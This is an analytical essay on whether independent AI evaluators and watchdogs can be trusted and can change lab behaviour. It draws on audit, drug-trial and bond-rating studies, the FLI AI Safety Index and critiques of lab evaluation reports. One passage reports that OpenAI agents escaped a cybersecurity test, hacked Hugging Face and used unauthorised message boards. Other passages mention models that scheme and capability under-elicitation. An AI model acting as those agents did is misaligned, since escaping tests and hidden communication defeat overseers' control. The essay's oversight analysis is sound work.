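The most direct test took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict. Auditors need technical qualifications and must be recertified every two years. They can't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and they can lose their certification for a false report.

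In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew these back-checks could happen. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy.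 The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also visited a sample of factories audited under the old rules, where the auditors' incentives had not changed. Auditors reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, and put 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

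Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent but didn't disappear. Auditors still put 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks put only 14 percent there.

The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group enlarge the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than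 10 percent of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases over ten times the limit.

These are large effects from a well-designed experiment, but they don't show that taking the client's money corrupted the auditors. The new rules changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the work. Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these changes, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no better work. An auditor who faced back-checks but still needed factories to hire him would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The one partial clue to the separate effects is that reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began.

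Outside evaluators of AI have mostly changed only how they are paid. METR takes no fee, but a lab still decides whether to invite it, and nobody routinely repeats its measurements. Illinois's audit law will require audits but let developers commission them, as the old system in Gujarat did. On this evidence, refusing a lab's money might achieve less on its own than evaluators hope, and a lab could pay for its own audits without much harm if somebody else picked the auditors and spot-checked their work.

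The experiment is also better evidence about honesty than about judgment. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often where the new rules applied. They knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when it paid; they hadn't come to believe that dirty factories were clean. Rogero and Elmore fear a slower change, in which an employee sincerely adopts her employer's view. An auditor who spends about three days a year at a textile plant faces much less of that pressure than a researcher who spends two years on a lab's safety team.

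Auditors under both the old and new rules could enter the factories and take samples. The experiment had no group that judged the factories from published documents alone, so it doesn't show that a watchdog without access would have done better than a compromised auditor with it. For the researcher with two job offers, the Gujarat experiment is a stronger argument for an evaluator with guaranteed access than for either offer.

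Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI evaluations are nearly as easy to check, because two teams can run the same test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. But no one can check an estimated 30 percent chance of extinction by taking a second measurement. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and they suggest that longer assignments may suit work in which an auditor needs a long time to learn the client's business. Evaluators embedded at a lab also need a long time to learn its work.

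There are too few frontier labs to repeat the experiment by assigning evaluators to companies at random. Researchers might be able to randomise individual evaluations instead, by giving teams with different ties to a lab the same transcripts and comparing what they find.

### Drug trials and bond ratings

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that compared such trials with others. The review included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of independently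 funded trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of company-sponsored trials did.

Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, though only six papers addressed this. Their most worrying finding is that the usual checks of a trial's quality don't explain why sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress that researchers have no validated way to detect such subtle biases. A reader could therefore find nothing wrong with the methods of a sponsored trial that favours its sponsor.

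But nobody assigned sponsors to these trials at random. A company that expects a drug to fail may never pay for a large trial of it, so its trials could succeed more often even if researchers run them without bias. The review also doesn't show how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit. Nineteen papers compared the size of the effects, but Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that their results varied too much in form and content to combine.

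Partial independence may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Openness made no such difference, as results favoured the sponsor in 90 percent of trials that made their full protocol available and 84 percent of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper covers only the most cited trials, and favourable results may attract citations.

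The comparison with AI is closest when a lab pays for an assessment of its own model, and the risk that funding skews the result may be greater there than in drug research. A drug company needs its researchers to find a benefit, whereas a lab usually hopes that an evaluator will find no danger, and an evaluator can produce that result just by not looking very hard.

Bond ratings show the effect of money more cleanly, because two agencies rated the same bonds but began charging borrowers at different times. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did before the switch,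 but its ratings then rose to match Moody's.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the borrower about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, or where the borrower had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by borrowers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It reinterprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that the ratings became more informative. A plausible reason is that borrowers share more information with agencies they pay. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been low partly because it had less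 information.

Bias explains the selective rise in ratings better than private information does, although private information might also matter most for shaky borrowers. Ratings could become more accurate overall and still be too high for the agencies' best customers. A pessimist at a lab faces the same difficulty, because the relationship that might bias her assessment could also give her the information she needs to make a good one. Bond investors eventually learn which companies default and can compare the agencies' accuracy, but nobody will be able to score predictions of an AI catastrophe that way.

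### Whether readers discount an interested source

The independence argument also assumes that audiences discount assessments from people with a stake in the conclusion. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this on American doctors. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three made-up drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. They described trials of high, medium and low quality, and varied the funding note at random. Some summaries didn't mention funding, some credited the government's National Institutes of Health, and others named a drug company and added that the lead author was its consultant.

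Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* explains that the odds of a doctor giving a trial a higher score for rigour, confidence in the results or willingness to prescribe were roughly twice as high when the NIH had funded it as when a company had. Quality mattered more, as the odds of a higher confidence score were five to six times as high for a well-designed trial as for a poor one.

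According to Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), the researchers were uneasy that doctors had marked down even large, well-designed trials that a company had paid for. They thought a trial's methods should count for more than its funding. But if sponsorship can bias a trial in ways that quality checks miss, as the review of drug trials suggests, marking down a company-funded trial that looks sound is a reasonable precaution.

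Respect for the NIH may explain part of the gap. Scientific American points out that the NIH turns away most applicants, so its name is a sign of excellence. An AI watchdog funded by donations may avoid the suspicion that lab funding attracts, but not gain that kind of prestige.

Two later experiments did not find the effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, had 354 French general practitioners each read a summary of a real company-funded trial with a favourable result. A third of the doctors saw no funding note, a third saw the sponsor's name, and a third saw both the sponsor's name and the authors' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' confidence in the conclusions differed between groups by at most 0.6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiment was only big enough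 to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, had Dutch psychiatrists each read one summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it at 4.76. When the researchers asked afterwards, the psychiatrists agreed strongly that drug companies can influence results, but they hadn't applied this to the trial they read about.

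The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the one the independence argument depends on. Readers sometimes discount an interested source, perhaps mainly when the disclosure is prominent and they can compare the source with a respected alternative. These readers were all doctors, who have some training in judging a trial. Legislators and journalists can't easily judge an AI evaluation on its methods, so they may rely more on who wrote it. But a watchdog can't count on that, because if the Dutch result carries over, people who distrust AI companies in general may read a lab-funded report without discounting it, and give the watchdog no credit for having refused the money.

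### Warnings from people with something to lose

People tend to find a statement more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for more powerful courts than when he argued for weaker ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken offered an explanation in 1978. Listeners look for reasons why a speaker might hold a view, such as a one-sided background, or express it, such as a wish to please the audience. If those reasons would have led the speaker to the opposite view, listeners conclude that the facts must have persuaded him.

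To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab is hiding a serious danger. She expects a well-known outside pessimist to sound the alarm 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and 85 percent of the time if it isn't. She expects a particular employee to speak out 20 percent of the time if it is real and 2 percent of the time if it isn't. A warning from the pessimist should raise her estimate only to about 22 percent, while one from the employee should raise it to about 71 percent.

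An outside pessimist may know as much as a lab employee and be as honest, but her warning gives a legislator little information because he expected it whether or not the risk was serious. A worried insider may be more convincing, which counts against the argument for independence.

Reassurance works the other way round. If the same pessimist looks into the lab and reports no hidden danger, the legislator should cut her estimate of the danger's probability from 20 percent to about 8. If the employee says nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 17. An outside pessimist is therefore most persuasive when reporting good news, and a watchdog that sincerely praises labs when they deserve it will also make its warnings less predictable.

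Tijdink and colleagues partly tested this idea, because half their summaries reported that the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects. Psychiatrists found this bad news more credible than good news, by 5.10 points to 4.29. If they had been reasoning about interests, they should have found bad news especially credible when the drug's maker had paid for the trial, but they didn't. However, these readers gave the funding no weight at all, so the result may show only that people have to notice an interest before they find a statement against it more credible.

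With AI, the audience may also disagree about where the speaker's interest lies. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction helps labs sell their products will hear an employee's warning as advertising. That suspicion fits the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" with their companies' endorsement better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his equity. A survey could test whom people believe about the danger by giving them the same warning from an employee, a former employee and a campaigner, and asking how worried each version made them. A poll on trust in AI companies wouldn't settle this, because someone can distrust a lab's assurances and still believe the engineer who contradicts them.

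### What outsiders depend on

People outside the labs have interests too, partly because of who funds them. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades Anthropic and its rivals. Some people in the industry suspect that these donors' money buys regulation that would suit Anthropic, while some who want to stop frontier development suspect that it buys gentle treatment of the company. Both could be right, since a funder could favour strict rules in general and still go easy on one lab.

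Research on Moody's gives some reason to take this worry seriously. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers the decade after the agency sold shares to the public, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of it. Moody's rated companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment, and the researchers couldn't explain it by the companies' characteristics or by better information at Moody's.

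An evaluator can thus favour a company because of the evaluator's backers, even if the company pays it no more than other companies do. Bak-Coleman suspects a similar influence from charities that pass money from AI investors to AI evaluators. The parallel is imperfect because Moody's shareholders could profit directly from a flattering rating, while a donor may plan to give away everything his stake in a lab earns. But his charity's future budget would still depend on the lab's value, and the groups it supports would know that.

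Personal ties are harder to study. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Disclosing this was right, but readers can't calculate how far to discount a judgment for a friendship, and the experiments on doctors suggest that many wouldn't try.

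Donations from lab staff, some of which Anthropic matches, could create a newer form of dependence. A safety group that refuses Anthropic's money could still end up relying on people whose wealth comes from the company. A small organisation with no other large donor would find these donations harder to refuse than METR does.

Some outsiders have the opposite bias. A watchdog's supporters often give because they think the danger is great, and a report that a lab has improved might disappoint them. Journalists also have more use for an alarming finding than a dull one. Bond ratings are again a rough parallel, because investors who pay for ratings have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings of a company shifted with their client's position in it. The evidence is preliminary, but it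 suggests that taking money from a lab's critics instead of the lab may only change the direction of the bias.

People without paying clients still have career incentives. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made this point in a reply to Kesselheim and colleagues, Scientific American reports. He noted that government-funded researchers have strong incentives to produce studies that change practice, because these bring recognition and promotion. An AI watchdog's staff may want their work to change policy for the same reasons, and a finding that nothing is wrong rarely changes policy.

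The hope of a lab job pulls a critic back towards leniency. No experiment has measured how strongly, but Tijdink and colleagues found a faint parallel. Psychiatrists who had recently met with a drug company's representative rated the invented trial 0.63 points more credible than others did, and the few who had taken company money rated it 1.27 points higher. These readers had nothing to gain from a drug that didn't exist, so contact with the industry may have made them more trusting in general. Trusting doctors may also be more willing to see representatives. A young critic who spends her weekends with lab employees, and might apply to join them next year, could be similarly trusting without ever deciding to soften a report.

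A watchdog can't remove all these pressures, but some of them partly cancel out. The study of investor-paid ratings suggests that it helps to have readers who might catch a distortion, since participants showed less bias when the company they rated had more sophisticated investors. Lab employees can help a watchdog in a similar way by pointing out where its criticism is wrong. They have much less reason to point out where it has been too kind, so a watchdog that shows its drafts only to the labs will tend to correct itself mainly where it was too harsh. It would do better to send the drafts to somebody like Samin as well.

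## Whether public scorecards change what labs do

A watchdog can be accurate and widely trusted without changing what labs do. Scorecards are meant to change labs' behavior by making companies easy to compare, so that a lab with a poor grade may lose standing with recruits, customers and legislators. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The researcher with two job offers might do this work at the watchdog, so she has reason to ask whether the pressure has any effect.

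### One person's scorecard

Anyone making a scorecard has to choose criteria, weight them, gather evidence on every company, find graders and publish the results. Most of these choices require judgment as well as facts. Safety researchers disagree, for example, about whether a lab should lose points for letting anyone download its models.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He listed actions that labs could take to make AI safer and used public information to judge which ones each lab was taking. He grouped these criteria into categories and weighted them by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company.

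He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. The new version covered seven companies, and most of the marks were very low. The best company got 70 percent for doing safety research and helping outsiders do it, and the best mark for testing models for dangerous capabilities was 44 percent. No company got more than 8 percent for preparing for models that scheme, meaning they fake good behaviour to gain power. The best mark for preparing to protect models from the most capable spies was 5 percent.

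Different weights could have changed some rankings, but not easily. One company got 70 percent for research and 4 percent for scheming, while a rival got 52 and 8. If the total were an equal average of these two categories, the first company would score 37 percent and the second 30. The second would rank higher only if scheming made up more than about 82 percent of the total.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, and the reply was that they were much better than nothing. Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100 percent, or 37, was supposed to mean.

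A lab's score of 37 percent reflects one person's opinions about which actions matter and how far the lab has taken them, so it doesn't mean the lab is 37 percent safe. Some of the scores are still informative. The best company scored 8 percent on scheming, and even if the right figure were 4 or 15, a reader would still learn that no company had done much about scheming. A gap of a few points between two companies is much less reliable. Stein-Perlman told visitors to his site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

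He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He gave no reason in his notice and said he might return or hand the site to someone else. In his profile, he now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropists concerned with the long-term future. In one of his last newsletters, he had called xAI's new safety framework dreadful. He later reported that xAI hadn't replied and that he had heard no disagreement, according to Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*.

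AI Lab Watch had nearly every kind of independence a watchdog could want, but nobody else was obliged to keep it going. In July 2026, FLI still listed its last update as 15 September 2025. A scorecard quickly becomes less useful when labs rewrite their policies several times a year. The researcher might contribute more by taking over AI Lab Watch than by working at a larger group.

Some of the site's work has passed to FLI, which uses Stein-Perlman's records of the labs' safety research and adds newer papers. FLI also borrows from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates only the labs' published safety frameworks. SaferAI looks at how a company identifies risks, how it measures them against stated limits, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. FLI adopted these headings for one part of its index and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading. If both groups criticise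 the same framework, their findings aren't fully independent, because a mistake in the shared evidence could mislead both.

### The AI Safety Index

Unlike Stein-Perlman, who relied on himself, FLI relies on a panel. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, volunteered to give each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about.

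FLI let the reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. It averaged their grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Points short of next grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 0.29 |
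| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | 0.38 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | 0.13 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | 0.37 |

The last column follows from the American grading scale that FLI uses, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. All nine grades fit a rule that a company must reach a letter's value to earn it. OpenAI therefore dropped from a C+ to a C because it was 0.02 short. (FLI's own report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the table and calls it a C+ in the text.)

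An extra 0.12 in any one of the six domains would have closed that gap. One step up, such as from C to C+, is worth 0.3. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, OpenAI's score would have been the average of 42 grades, and raising one grade by one step would have added about 0.007. About three such steps would have restored the C+. One reviewer raising one grade from C to B would also have been enough, adding about 0.024. Since not every reviewer graded every domain, each grade counted for more than this. In a domain with only two reviewers, one step by one of them would have been enough.

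Google DeepMind scored 0.01 above the cutoff for a C, and Meta scored 0.02 above the cutoff for a D+. If FLI had rounded each score to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine companies would have received a better grade. Anthropic would have had a B-, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed. The ranking near the top is much more robust than the letter grades, because Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27.

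A pessimist might object more to the equal weights than to the rounding. She cares most about existential safety, which covers a lab's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed people, but it makes up only a sixth of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade in it, a D+, and six companies got an F. If it made up half the total, with the other five domains sharing the rest, Anthropic's overall score would fall to between 2.1 and 2.3, a C. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI, so the change would affect how alarming the results look more than which lab looks best.

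### What the graders can't see

FLI sent the companies 35 questions about practices they rarely disclose, such as how they use new models internally. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also hold the top five places in its ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because FLI counts it as one of ten indicators of information sharing.

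If reviewers weighted those ten indicators equally, going from no credit to an A on this one would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI, which filled in the grader's form in 2025 but not in 2026, missed a D- by 0.05. The reviewers may have weighted the indicators quite differently, and xAI's answers might have revealed new faults. But filling in the form could plausibly decide whether a company passes.

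FLI admits that it can't verify the companies' claims individually and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell whether a lab is doing poor safety work or just describing it poorly, so a lab that describes its work well could score better than the work deserves. The reviewers did show some skepticism. Four companies without a safety framework got a little credit in that domain for signing general safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed those as generic. FLI doesn't grade how well labs protect their models from theft, because they disclose so little about it.

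FLI's index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. Days after FLI published the index, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but OpenAI didn't reveal this until August, so reviewers working from public documents couldn't have taken it into account.

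The reviewers' written comments are sounder than the grade. They complained that labs hardly examine the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of outside testing related to internal use. It said that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after a period of broad internal use, and FLI recommended that it assess the risks of such use beforehand. Penalizing OpenAI for that disclosure would give every other lab a reason to say nothing, which is a problem for any scorecard that depends on the labs' openness.

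FLI also campaigns for restrictions on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, who said in the index's press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans scandalous. In its scoring, FLI counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that sincerely thinks such a ban would do harm could reasonably object to losing credit for saying so.

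These facts don't show that the grades are wrong. People who have studied the danger closely often want to do something about it, so a panel without campaigners might also lack expertise. Other readers may suspect the opposite bias, because FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which ranked first. FLI could help readers judge both suspicions by publishing each reviewer's grades, or at least the spread in each domain. It keeps individual grades confidential, which may protect reviewers whose students want jobs at the labs, but readers can't see whether one very harsh or lenient reviewer determined a result.

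### How the labs responded

The *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and many other outlets covered the December 2025 edition of the index, according to FLI. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. If bad publicity were enough to change a lab, we would expect these three to improve.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, Meta rose from a D to a D+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. Overall, one company improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Over the full year from July 2025 to July 2026, the highest score barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.66, while the second highest rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and the third from 1.76 to 2.01.

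Small changes in a lab's grade between editions are hard to interpret. In 2026, FLI added two indicators of current harm, on safety incidents and military work, and one new reviewer joined the panel, so a lab could get a different grade without changing what it does. Reviewers may also expect more from a lab as its models become more dangerous, even though FLI asks them to apply absolute standards.

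Meta's rise is the best candidate for an effect of the index. It published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests of its models, both of which FLI encourages. But the reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership. FLI also notes that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. These frameworks are the clearest improvement that FLI reports, but the companies would have produced them to meet legal requirements even if they had ignored FLI.

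A better test is whether labs adopt recommendations that the law doesn't force on them, especially expensive ones, and they mostly seem not to. No company ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and the reviewers found that few frameworks state numerical limits on risk, a weakness they had noted in earlier editions. Four leading labs have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which is the opposite of what FLI wants. Anthropic was one of them, and the reviewers condemned its retreat, but it still came first with an unchanged C+.

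The labs might have retreated further without the index. A manager might also have used a poor grade to win an argument for a safety measure, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. The five companies that answered FLI's questions evidently thought it worth some of their staff's time, which shows that they care somewhat about how they look, but not that any of them changed how it builds AI. Their answers are now on the public record, where other critics can use them.

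### When investors' ratings shamed polluters

The evidence about ratings of ordinary companies is better. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms that received environmental ratings from KLD, an agency whose ratings helped investors choose socially responsible companies. KLD had expanded the number of firms it rated, so they could compare newly rated firms with others. The comparison matters because a firm with an unusually dirty year might well have a cleaner one next, whether or not anyone rated it.

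Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor ratings went on to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. They had predicted the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply or expected to gain a lot from improving. Their finding is the best reason to think that a scorecard can do more than attract headlines, because it is based on firms' emissions rather than their statements about them.

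AI labs fit the prediction only partly. Publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a model, yet DeepSeek and Mistral, which both got failing grades, had not published one. Perhaps they expected to gain nothing, since their customers may care more about price and performance, and few AI investors are likely to choose a lab by its safety grade. KLD's ratings were read by people with money who wanted to avoid polluters. If FLI's readers are mostly people who already distrust the labs, a company won't lose many customers over a poor grade.

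*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a later study of KLD's early ratings, which found that firms did worse after KLD had rated them favourably. Ratings might therefore improve the worst companies while making the best ones complacent. Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic, which had commercial reasons to loosen its pledge whatever its grade. FLI's harsh marking may limit this complacency, since a C+ gives even the top-ranked lab less to boast about.

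KLD's criticism was also more informative than its praise. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's ratings with firms' later records. Firms with more of the faults KLD called "concerns" later had slightly more pollution and more rule violations. KLD's lists of "strengths" didn't accurately predict either. If AI scorecards resemble KLD's, readers should pay more attention to what a lab has failed to do than to the credit it gets for policies and programmes. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD wasn't making the best use of public data, so a watchdog might improve its ratings without new access.

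A scorecard may work better if it covers more companies. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who found that rated firms cut their emissions further when KLD also rated their peers. Ratings could also affect firms that KLD hadn't rated. This supports FLI's decision to include weaker companies and Chinese ones, although nine labs may be too few, and too different from one another, to create the same pressure.

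Sharkey and Bromley could check firms' ratings against their factories' pollution because American manufacturers have to report it to the government. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI labs, so if Meta's grade rises again next year, outsiders won't easily know whether its models have become safer or its documents more complete. If governments required labs to report serious incidents and near misses in a standard form, researchers could start to check whether labs with better grades have fewer of them.

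## What commentary on safety frameworks has found and changed

A critic who quotes a lab's own documents is harder to dismiss than one who gives it a poor grade, which the lab can call an opinion. Besides its safety framework, a lab usually publishes an evaluation report, or system card, with each important new model, giving its test results and its conclusion about whether the model is dangerous. A critic can check whether the conclusion follows from the results and fits the framework, and whether the lab has quietly changed either document.

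### A claim about bioweapons

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman published it three months before he stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch. One of his examples concerns o3, the OpenAI model that did very well on FrontierMath.

OpenAI claimed that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, but could not yet do so. If o3 had crossed that line, OpenAI would have rated it "high" risk under its framework. As evidence, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation, the point where scores are too high to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts OpenAI used for comparison.

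OpenAI concluded that o3 couldn't yet give a novice meaningful help, even though it did at least as well as experts on these tests. Both could be true, but only with a further premise, which OpenAI didn't state. Perhaps it believed that making a pathogen takes practical skill that written questions don't test, or that novices wouldn't know what to ask. If OpenAI had written down such a premise, biologists could have disputed it. OpenAI also didn't say what result would have changed its mind. If even perfect scores would have left it confident that o3 couldn't meaningfully help novices, these tests couldn't support its conclusion.

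Stein-Perlman showed that OpenAI's published reasoning didn't rule out that o3 was dangerous, though he didn't show that it was. Any careful reader can check his claim. Eight months later Anthropic described the same gap in its own evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them didn't show the risk was high either. It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic may have reached this view entirely from its own results, but Stein-Perlman had already found the weak point from public documents.

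He found a different sort of problem by comparing Anthropic's reports. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology questions was too saturated to rule out dangerous abilities. In its report on Claude 4, it said the new models scored below the threshold on those questions but didn't mention its earlier verdict. A reader who saw only the later report would have found the score reassuring.

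He also suspected that the labs were underestimating their models because of poor elicitation, meaning that testers hadn't given a model the tools, instructions or repeated attempts that real users would. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts alone could produce a jump of that size, because a model that succeeds on 15 percent of independent attempts has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Whether one attempt or eight is the right measure depends on how easily a user could try again and recognise a success.

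Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these examples because labs reveal too little about their elicitation for outsiders to study it systematically. More formal studies have found related gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access, which readers need to judge the auditors' independence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard and called on developers to disclose more where their reporting was still limited.

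### The missing GPT-4o scorecard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a public scorecard with each model's risk level in every category the company tracked, before and after safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it said only that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category. Stein-Perlman, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, repeatedly pointed out the omission. OpenAI then added a short risk section near the bottom of its GPT-4o page. He wrote about that too, and five days later OpenAI published a system card with its test results and the scorecard. He was pleased, though he thought the card gave too little detail about the tests.

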